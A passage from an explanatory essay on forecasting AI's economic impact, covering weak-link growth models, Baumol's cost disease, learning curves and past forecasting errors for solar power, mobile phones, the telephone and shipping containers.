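Even if every firm adopted AI, reorganised around it and faced no rules against it, total output could rise much less than the gains in individual tasks suggest. Most products need many different tasks, and AI may improve only some of them. A weak link is a task that limits total output because other tasks cannot replace it. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

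Computing is the usual example from economic history. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the journal editor Timothy Taylor, points out that an ordinary desktop now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Average income in the United States nevertheless kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it had since 1870. Someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have predicted much faster growth.

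### The arithmetic of weak links

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If one input becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, firms raise their use of it relative to the other by about 10 × σ percent. When σ is below 1, use rises by less than the price falls, so the cheaper input takes a smaller share of spending. In the simplest model with two groups of tasks, output is:

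Y = (a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + b·N^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

X is the output of the tasks AI can do, N is the output of all the others, and a and b are their weights. At σ = 0.5 the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and the formula reduces to Y = 1/(a/X + b/N). If AI makes the tasks it can do free and unlimited, X goes to infinity and a/X falls to zero. If those tasks had accounted for a share s of spending, a/X made up the same share of the sum a/X + b/N. Removing it leaves 1 − s of the original sum, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

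Similarly, if a flight takes up half of a journey's time and becomes instantaneous, the journey still takes half as long as before, and no further improvement to the flight can shorten it.

The table shows the factor by which output would multiply if the tasks in each row became free and the other tasks stayed as they were. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives this factor as (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) for any elasticity σ below 1.

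| Share of output made free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would add about 2 percent to output at σ = 0.5 and less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. Making half of all tasks free would only double output at σ = 0.5. Taylor reports an estimate by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that replacing all cognitive labour, taken as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same result at σ = 0.2.

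In the table, the gain for half of all tasks rises from 19 percent to 700 percent as σ goes from 0.2 to 0.75, and economists do not know σ precisely enough to rule out most of that range.

The table also assumes that people whose tasks become free do no other useful work. Suppose people do all the work in an economy and AI takes over a third of it. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and are as productive as the people already there, the output of those tasks grows by half. Total output then rises by 78 percent instead of 19 percent at σ = 0.3, and by 125 percent instead of 50 percent at σ = 0.5. The overall gain therefore depends as much on how easily a displaced bookkeeper can become an electrician as on how good the bookkeeping software is.

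### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why concerts kept getting more expensive. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity is rising. As those industries' products get cheaper, spending shifts towards goods and services that are harder to improve, and overall growth slows. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea, known as Baumol's cost disease, to AI. They argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

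In the formula, if the economy starts as two equal halves with σ = 0.5 and the output of one half keeps doubling, the first doubling raises total output by 33 percent, the second by 20 percent, the third by 11 percent and the fourth by 6 percent. Over those four doublings, the improving half's share of spending falls from 50 percent to 6 percent. A forecaster who multiplies each new saving by the original 50 percent share, as the task formula does, will be further off with every doubling.

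Farming followed this path, shrinking from most of the economy before industrialisation to 1 or 2 percent of American GDP. Computers may be following it. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. The fall is consistent with an elasticity below 1. The earlier rise suggests that firms were giving computers new tasks fast enough to outweigh the effect of falling prices.

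Spending on something doesn't always shrink when it gets cheaper. Cotton cloth became far cheaper during Britain's Industrial Revolution, and textiles grew into a key part of the economy.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti used the weak-link model to estimate how much of past American growth came from automation. Their economy has a fixed set of tasks, and firms give each task to machines or to people, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches a task to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity on the day it happens. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines keep improving and people hardly do. This gives:

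TFP growth = growth from people and other sources + capital's share of income × machines' lead

To calculate how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs, Jones and Tonetti used total factor productivity growth in US private business, which averaged 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share of income, which averaged 0.35. They also needed to know how quickly tasks had moved to machines, which no statistical agency records.

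One study used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By the tool's estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did each year.

They also assumed that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people keep. The argument for this is Moravec's paradox, an observation by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while easy ones, such as walking, tend to be hard for them. People need a lot of labour to do tasks they are bad at, so machines would tend to take over labour-intensive tasks first.

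As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, which raises measured labour productivity. At σ = 0.3, moving 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks to machines each year raises labour productivity by 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent. That leaves at most −0.1 percent a year for people getting better at their tasks and everything else. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to account for the 1.2 percent growth in TFP.

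Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people did in 1950. Spending on the machine-made part of the economy would have shrunk, as in Baumol's account, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023 instead of reaching 42 percent. TFP growth would have been about 87 percent lower.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. It is 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5, and the higher value would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to estimate its error. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation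 and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution at only about half of past growth. Jones and Tonetti's calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as fast with fewer uses for them. The finding that better machines matter much more when they can also take on new tasks seems more reliable than the estimated size of the effect.

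### Two simulations of AI's effect

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over tasks in research as well as production. More output funds more research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises again. They simulated this loop at two speeds.

In the slower simulation, machines keep the 3.6-point lead they had across private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the faster simulation, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points. Growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so the date is best read as the point at which growth in the model becomes unbounded.

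The outcome also depends on whether some tasks will always need people. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. In the slower simulation, however, this makes no visible difference for 75 years, so data from the next few decades could not show whether growth will eventually stall or explode.

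The faster simulation starts from growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual US rate. The results have also changed a lot between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft had output 19 percent higher by 2060 in its main case, and by May the faster simulation reached 13 percent growth in 2040, according to slides by Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and warns that the weak links that slow AI's benefits may also speed up its harms.

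### Research aimed at the bottlenecks

In the simulations, a new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottleneck tasks. The weak-link model itself implies that the reward for doing so grows, because tasks that don't improve take up a growing share of spending. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) includes a related incentive in a model where machines learn from data. In that model, when tasks are poor substitutes, a disproportionate share of capital goes to tasks with little data, and automation keeps spreading fast enough to outweigh Baumol's effect.

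But companies have always had this incentive, and the 1.7 percent pace of automation already includes decades of research by firms trying to replace their most expensive labour. Self-driving cars, which Jones uses as an example, show how long this can take. The potential reward was already huge and obvious in 2005, when robot cars finished a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, but two decades later driverless taxis still operated in only some American cities. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes targeted research much faster than it used to be.

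AI might do that by improving AI. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent AI research speeding up further AI research, because it has only one general stock of ideas. But research also has weak links, such as experiments that take a fixed amount of time. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models of this problem, including one in which growth can explode despite the bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

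Coey also points out that in the model, either people or machines do each task, so better machines never make people better at their tasks. The model leaves out, for example, an electrician who rewires an old house faster with AI's advice. This matters a lot in the long run, because if a few tasks always need people, growth eventually depends on how fast people improve at them. Jones and Tonetti chose their figure for that improvement, 0.5 percent a year, largely by judgement.

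### AI as added labour

Coey next suggests counting AI agents as digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. Matthew Barnett made a similar calculation in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*. He used a language model to sort the tasks of American occupations and found that people could do 34 percent of them remotely. He then assumed that AI multiplied the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced people moved to other work. In his model, GDP doubled at σ = 0.5 and grew more than tenfold at σ = 10.

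Describing AI as labour makes little difference to the lower figure. In the weak-link formula, making 34 percent of tasks free multiplies output by 1/0.66, or 1.52. Moving half of the displaced workers into the remaining 66 percent of tasks multiplies output by a further 0.83/0.66, or 1.26. The two steps together multiply output by 1.9, almost the same as Barnett's doubling. A digital worker, like a machine, eases a bottleneck only if it can do the bottleneck task.

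The tenfold gain comes from the high elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work. Barnett bases that elasticity on the pandemic, when roughly a third of American workers moved online and GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He takes this as a sign that remote work can easily replace in-person work. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that government stimulus propped up output and that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it. The pandemic therefore didn't show how well remote work could replace physical tasks such as bricklaying.

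The same reply shows that an elasticity can change as the economy does. In its example, a country buys from an accounting firm, which needs mostly remote work, and a bricklaying firm, which needs mostly in-person work. Buyers can easily switch between the two, so the overall elasticity starts above 10, but both firms need some in-person work. As remote work becomes almost unlimited, the need for in-person work limits output. The elasticity falls below 1, and output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting value. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows that an elasticity measured over a small change is a poor guide to the effects of a thousandfold one. This is a problem for pessimists too, because Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 also comes from modest historical changes, mostly in how firms traded off capital against labour.

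### Parameters fitted to the past

Coey doubts that research will keep producing ideas by the same rules once AI can search and recombine the scientific literature. In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. One number measures the strength of the loop from ideas to output and back to research, and growth eventually explodes if it exceeds 1. This number is 0.95 in the slower simulation and about 2 in the faster one.

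Fairly small changes could push 0.95 above 1, so the model's prediction for the distant future is uncertain. But a number above 1 would not necessarily mean an explosion soon. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides, the number was 1.40, and infinite income was still 178 years away. For the next few decades, how fast machines take over tasks matters much more than whether the number is above 1.

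Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, focuses on that speed. He expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He argues that once people are no longer the weak links, the elasticity stops mattering. Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would hardly show the change.

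He is right about the logic, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model when machines can do everything. The disagreement is mainly about what robots will be able to do, and his evidence on that is thinner. He relies partly on how quickly AI has learned to complete longer computer tasks, and he assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern.

Robots that work also have to be built in large numbers. If Waymo's fleet of about 3,600 cars kept doubling every year, it would have about 58,000 cars in 2030, too few to matter to the national economy, and 59 million in 2040. McCluskey's 2040 forecast is more plausible than it may sound, but it depends on more than a decade of uninterrupted doubling in factories, mines and power plants. He himself expects energy to be among the later bottlenecks. The elasticity between energy and everything else would then matter for the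 same reason the elasticity between people and machines matters now.

### When bottlenecks move

A forecaster who treats today's bottlenecks as permanent also neglects context. The infinite-software calculation is correct if nothing else changes, but companies with free software would reorganise around it, and some of it would help to automate other work. Jones and Tonetti present the calculation as a warm-up exercise and drop this assumption in their simulations, but anyone who quotes the 2 percent as a forecast for 2050 is still assuming that nothing else will change.

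The same mistake in 1950 would have led to a large underestimate. Machines and other capital then earned about 35 percent of business income. At σ = 0.3, making everything they did free would have multiplied output by (1/0.65)^(0.3/0.7), a gain of about 20 percent. That would have looked like a generous upper limit on what better machines could ever add. But TFP rose by about 140 percent between 1950 and 2023, and by Jones and Tonetti's accounting almost all of the increase came from machines improving and taking over tasks that people used to do.

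Some bottlenecks will last longer than others. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, calming a patient with dementia through the night and playing professional sport. A good enough robot could do the rewiring, but even a better one would not replace professional athletes, because spectators want to watch people play. Long-run forecasters need to identify which bottlenecks better technology is likely to remove, and when.

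## Falling costs and growing demand

The task formula and the weak-link model both take the cost of a technology as given. In practice, the cost and the number of users often affect each other. Forecasts that leave out this feedback are usually too low, but forecasts that include the growing demand and leave out the falling cost of serving it can be far too high.

### From use to lower cost and back

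Solar panels get cheaper as factories make more of them, because engineers gain practice and bigger orders pay for bigger factories. Solar then becomes worthwhile for buyers who had rejected it, and their orders let the makers expand again.

The learning curve describes the first half of this loop. Its other name is Wright's law, after the engineer Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft production in 1936:

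C = C₁ × Q^(−b)

Q is cumulative production (all the units made so far), C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. At b = 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20 percent. After ten doublings, Q has grown about a thousandfold, and a product whose first unit cost $100 costs 100 × 0.8^10, or about $10.70.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that energy from solar panels grew by 44 percent a year for 30 years. At that rate, cumulative production doubles about every 1.9 years. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 11 percent a year. The actual long-run fall was close to 10 percent a year.

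The second half of the loop depends on price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 2, a 20 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by 56 percent and total spending by 25 percent. If it is 0.5, the same cut raises the quantity sold by only 12 percent, and total spending falls by 11 percent. Total spending grows as the price falls only when the elasticity is above 1.

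The loop rarely sustains fast growth alone. If price follows cost, yearly sales are proportional to Q^(bε), where Q is cumulative production and ε is the elasticity of demand. The percentage growth rate of cumulative production then falls over time unless bε is at least 1. At b = 0.32, that requires an elasticity of about 3.1. Demand for most products is less responsive than that, so rapid growth usually also needs rising incomes, better quality or subsidies.

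Most technologies don't follow a falling cost curve. Way and colleagues point out that fossil fuels cost about as much after inflation as they did 140 years ago, that carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years, and that nuclear power has become more expensive. They also caution that cumulative production does not itself cause costs to fall, but accompanies things that do, such as research. In tests on past data, a rule that lowers the cost by a fixed percentage each year predicts about as well as one based on cumulative production. The choice between them matters for policy even where their forecasts agree, because under the fixed-percentage rule a subsidy would not make a technology cheaper any sooner.

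### Solar power

Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how the cost of installing solar power would change between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that build integrated assessment models, the large simulations of energy, economy and climate that inform international climate policy. On average, they projected a fall of 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. The cost fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of about 80 percent instead of 23 percent, so the average projection for 2020 was almost four times the actual cost.

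Even the projections that assumed the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest innovation put the cost of solar electricity well above its actual level, so missing climate policy does not explain the error. Many of the models also included a learning curve, but the modellers restricted it by setting minimum costs and limits on how fast countries could install panels.

Modellers imposed these restrictions because many of the models calculate the cheapest energy mix with perfect knowledge of future costs, so an unrestricted learning curve makes them build solar faster than anyone plausibly could. But nobody knew where the limits should be, and real costs repeatedly fell below the cost floors. Both restrictions also push the projections towards higher solar costs and less solar.

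The modellers call their results projections, not forecasts, and their results for mature fuels were better. Still, a published forecast from 2010 that used plain Wright's law came much closer to the 2020 cost than any model projection of the time. Way and colleagues' method also did well when tested on past data, but the test used the number of panels that people went on to install. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess that number, which depended partly on subsidies that governments had not yet introduced, such as the guaranteed national price for solar power that China set in 2011.

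Professional caution probably contributed. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80 percent in ten years, as solar's had just done. Forecasts have since improved, but according to pv magazine, BloombergNEF's first-quarter forecasts of solar installations have averaged about 10 percent too low since 2011. Costs do not always fall smoothly. Solar prices rose in 2021 because of a shortage of polysilicon, the main raw material, then dropped steeply when supply recovered, which none of the 40 studies in one comparison had foreseen.

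### Mobile phones

In the usual version of a well-known story, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, counted 109.5 million at the end of 2000, about 120 times as many.

AT&T probably did have a forecast of about 900,000, but it is uncertain whether McKinsey made it and what price the forecaster assumed. In August 1993, the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* attributed the number to an unnamed consultant's study, which had apparently persuaded AT&T's executives to play down the technology. About a year later, the marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia attributed it to AT&T's own Bell Labs. Later retellings, such as WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, name McKinsey, and one newsletter, So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were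 a small market*, presents the 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world. None of these four sources reproduces the study or gives its title.

Stronger evidence comes from later forecasts, which were also too low. *Forecasting Market Demand for New Telecommunications Services* (McBurney, Parsons and Green, 2000) quotes the head of forecasting at the International Telecommunication Union as saying that forecasts by equipment makers, operators and consultants had "consistently underestimated" the market. In 1995, when forecasters had ten years of growth to learn from, credible forecasts of the number of subscribers worldwide in 2000 ranged from 200 to 350 million. The actual number was about 740 million.

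Falling prices explain much of the growth. Sheth and Sisodia write that a handheld phone cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s and that the cheapest cost less than $100 ten years later. Personal users made up a quarter of American buyers in 1988 and nearly half of customers by 1994. Between 1993 and 2000, according to RCR Wireless, the price of a minute fell by 64 percent, the average user talked 82 percent more, and the number of subscribers rose by 584 percent. Total minutes therefore grew about 12-fold, which implies a price elasticity of demand of about 2.5.

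That figure overstates the effect of price, because better coverage, smaller phones and rising incomes also contributed to the growth. The price fell partly because the rules changed. The FCC at first allowed only two operators in each area, and in most areas they charged nearly the same. By 2000, three-quarters of Americans lived where at least five companies competed. A 1980 estimate of how many people would pay thousands of dollars for a heavy phone with patchy coverage might have been right, but that product had almost disappeared by 2000.

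### Saturated demand and jobs

Elasticity also determines whether automation adds or removes jobs in an industry. If each worker makes A units and customers buy D units, the industry employs D/A people. If productivity rises by 1 percent and competition lowers the price by the same amount, sales rise by ε percent, where ε is the elasticity, and employment changes by about ε − 1 percent. Employment therefore grows by about 1 percent if the elasticity is 2 and falls by about 0.5 percent if it is 0.5.

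The economist Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, estimated how this elasticity changed in three American industries.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose almost 30-fold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed roughly three times as many workers. By the time of later productivity gains, customers already had enough cloth, and the number of production workers making woven textiles fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused some of these losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand.

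Bessen attributes this to people valuing some uses of a product more than others. They will pay a lot for a first set of clothes but buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. Price cuts make many new uses affordable while the price is high, but few once it is low.

The model fits the data closely, but Bessen assumed a bell-shaped (lognormal) distribution of values, which guarantees that elasticity falls as the price drops. The data could therefore show only when elasticity fell below 1. The model also leaves out new products and substitutes, either of which could restart or end the growth in demand.

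A high exposure score for weavers in 1820 would have suggested heavy job losses, yet employment grew for decades. The same score in 1958 would have correctly suggested a decline. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2019), the published version of the study, predicts that today's technologies will shrink some industries and expand others. A forecaster therefore needs a demand elasticity for each product. Demand for tax returns has little room to grow because most households file one a year, while demand for software may have a great deal.

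### The internet and the power grid

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that it was reasonable to expect half of the US electric grid to power the "digital-Internet economy" within ten years. They put the 1999 share at 13 percent, with the internet accounting for 8 percentage points. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the argument it started.

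They did consider efficiency, but judged that demand for computing was growing much faster. One of their own examples is evidence against this, because they expected the leading chip to have 67 times as many transistors in about a decade while drawing less than twice the power.

The larger mistake was the starting level. Huber and Mills assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, put the figure for a computer and monitor at 150 to 200 watts, and estimated that all office, telephone and network equipment used about 3 percent of US electricity. To rise from 13 to 50 percent in ten years, the share must grow 14 percent a year. At that rate, a share of 3 percent would reach less than 12 percent, so a correct baseline would have removed most of the forecast's excess even without accounting for efficiency.

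Efficiency then accounted for much of the rest, as makers added sleep modes and flat screens. Trellis' *Jonathan Koomey stop worrying about IT power consumption* reports that data centres used about 2 percent of US electricity in 2010. That figure excludes desktop computers and networks, so computing as a whole used more, but still far less than half. The forecast may also have been partly salesmanship. Mills was science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal suppliers' association, and the society published the report behind the article.

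### AI prices, revenue and investment

The price of AI has fallen much faster than the price of solar panels or phone calls. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Estimates vary widely with the test and the score, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Research accounts for part of the fall. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year.

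Customers' bills do not fall 13-fold, because customers move to newer models and give them longer tasks. Sellers also cannot keep charging high prices for an old level of performance, because open models soon match it. By the measures in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, open models that run on a home graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. A revenue forecast that multiplies today's use by tomorrow's price will be far too low, and one that assumes today's price will last will be too high unless demand grows enough to offset the price drop.

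So far demand has grown faster than prices have fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that spending pays for research and for customers the company only expects to win, so it overstates current demand. But by May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were bringing in revenue at a rate of tens of billions of dollars a year (Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* compares their revenue per employee with that of other technology companies).

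Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value on 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable and cheap model. Many investors sold because they reasoned that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. That follows only if the price elasticity of demand for AI is below 1, and spending on data centres kept rising.

The table compares some dated forecasts with what happened. The first row comes from a Goldman Sachs comparison. The company figures come from public statements and press reports of what the companies told investors.

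| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Financial analysts, at the start of both 2024 and 2025: capital spending by the largest cloud companies will grow about 20 percent that year | More than 50 percent in both years |
| OpenAI, autumn 2024: revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025 | About $13 billion |
| Anthropic, early 2025: revenue of $12 billion in 2027 in its base case | Already above that annual rate by May 2026 |
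| Intel, 2024: more than $500 million in sales of its Gaudi AI chips that year | Intel gave up the target in October |

The analysts expected much slower growth just as cheaper and better models were attracting more customers, partly for uses nobody had planned. OpenAI's forecast covered only the next year and came close. Intel's forecast was too high even though the market was booming, which shows that growing demand for a technology does not reach every company selling it. Intel blamed a change of product generation and software that customers found hard to use, and buyers could choose Nvidia's chips, which already worked with their programs.

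Some forecasts of spending were too low, but the spending could still prove excessive, because companies build data centres for customers they expect to have.

Most electricity forecasts made between 2023 and 2025 concern 2028 or later, so nobody can check their accuracy yet. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Koomey did his earlier work, estimated in December 2024 that data centres used 1.9 percent of US electricity in 2018 and 4.4 percent in 2023, and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent in 2028. Efficiency gains had kept the share at about 2 percent for most of the 2010s, but it more than doubled between 2018 and 2023. Anyone who had concluded from the failed 1999 forecast that efficiency would always keep up with demand would have missed that increase.

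A forecaster can check the upper estimate by working out what it would cost to build. Data centres would use 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, up from 176 in 2023, which is about 46 more gigawatts of continuous demand. Epoch AI puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so the increase would cost about $1.75 trillion, or $350 billion a year for five years. That yearly figure is slightly less than the four largest cloud companies spent worldwide on all their capital projects in 2025. Expanding data centres until they used half as much electricity as the whole US uses today would cost more than $8 trillion.

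## New uses and follow-on inventions

When phone calls and solar panels got cheaper, people mostly bought more of what they already understood. Other technologies had their largest effects through uses nobody had in mind at the start, or through later inventions that made those uses possible. These gains belong in the multiplier, which no trial of the technology can measure.

### Why inventors misjudge uses

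The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, asked why people so often fail to foresee the effects of inventions that already work. One reason is that the first version is usually poor. In the late 1940s Thomas Watson senior, the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers. Rosenberg thinks Watson may have been right about the market for machines like ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, which had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. But Watson did not foresee how small, cheap and reliable later computers would be.

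People tend to treat a new technology as an accessory to the system they know. In the 1830s and 1840s, they expected railways to feed the canals and run only where the terrain ruled canals out. Guglielmo Marconi expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use his radio for private messages to places that wires could not reach, and did not foresee broadcasting.

An invention's value can also depend on another invention that does not exist yet. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to the telephone business. A laser was no use for phone calls without glass fibre that could carry its light over long distances, and the fibre of the early 1960s could not. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, carried 40,000.

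Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal, and he deliberately chose innovations that had proved important. His cases help explain why people underestimate successes, but they can't show how often that happens, since most attempts at innovation fail. Some of his own examples show how people can overestimate a new technology. Concorde flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. Old technologies also improve when newer ones compete with them. Between 1850 and 1880, as steamships became competitors, shipbuilders cut the crew a sailing ship needed by two-thirds.

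He also argues that people often don't know a technology's eventual uses, so they have no useful probabilities to work with. This seems right only about particular uses, as does Greenstein's similar claim about language models. Steam engines, electricity and computers all found major uses outside the industries they started in. Recognising such a technology early is hard, because people usually call a technology general-purpose only after its new uses have appeared.

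### The telephone

In a popular business story, the telegraph company Western Union declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 in 1876 because its managers thought the telephone was a toy. Many retellings quote an internal memo that calls the plan to put telephones in every city "idiotic on the face of it". Wondermark's *True Stuff* traces the memo to a 1968 engineering journal, whose contributor had pieced it together from two older copies of unknown origin. The memo's supposed recipient, Chauncey Depew, was a railway lawyer, not the president of Western Union as the story has it.

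Western Union probably did receive an offer. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2002) cites letters suggesting that Bell's backer, Gardiner Hubbard, negotiated with the company from October 1876 to December 1877. But no such talks appear in the letterbooks of Western Union's presidents before February 1878. The price comes from Bell's assistant, another Thomas Watson, who first told the story publicly almost forty years later.

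The refusal was also less foolish than it looks. William Orton, who ran Western Union, knew the work of the rival inventor Elisha Gray. The company bought Gray's patents and paid Thomas Edison to design a better telephone. Hubbard himself wrote in January 1878 that he doubted anyone could make a valuable instrument under Bell's 1876 patents, and that the valuable features were in the 1877 patents. Western Union tried to take the telephone business, then gave it up in an 1879 contract with Bell.

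Orton seems to have missed how many people would want to talk. His company concentrated on short commercial messages, and American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* puts its traffic in 1876 at nearly 20 million messages. By 1900, according to US historical statistics, Americans were making nearly 8 million telephone calls a day. A forecaster who counted each of those telegrams as a future phone call would have predicted fewer calls for a whole year than Americans made in three days in 1900.

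Other people had high hopes for the telephone as a way to broadcast. Bell impressed the judges at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy over the wire. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Budapest, which offered news, share prices, concerts and plays and eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. Radio later took over this use. Some of the telephone's early enthusiasts thus expected it to be used for broadcasting, while Marconi expected radio to carry private messages, roughly the reverse of how the two were later used.

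Telephone companies also resisted social conversation, which became one of the main uses of the telephone at home. The sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) found from the history of American telephone advertising that promoters expected people to use the telephone as they had used the telegraph, and did not intend it for gossip, but customers chatted anyway. Fischer's *America Calling*, a study of three Californian communities, describes how the industry at first vigorously discouraged women's sociable calls and later promoted them. A forecaster who asked the companies what telephones were for would have got a poor answer, even though the companies knew the equipment best.

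Collections of failed predictions are weak evidence about how well people forecast. The American Heritage column repeats a remark by the physicist Lord Kelvin that radio had no future, without giving a source. It also says that Orton called the telephone an "electrical toy", a claim with some support, since Hochfelder traces the word "toy" to an 1884 book. These collections also leave out predictions that came true, which the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool included when he scored early forecasts about the telephone.

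### The shipping container

The shipping container needed hardly any new technology. It is a metal box that cranes can move between ships, trucks and trains without anyone unpacking it. In *The Box* (2006), the economist and journalist Marc Levinson describes the voyage that made it famous, in which the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston in April 1956. Loading them cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo on an ordinary ship.

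Planners used that saving to predict how much existing trade would move into containers. According to Levinson, study after study in the 1960s extended current trends in imports and exports and assumed that the cargo would gradually shift into containers. Around 1960 the economist Benjamin Chinitz expected containers to help factories near New York by making it cheaper to ship goods to the South. He thought containers would hardly affect clothing, the region's largest manufacturing industry, because transport was a small part of its costs.

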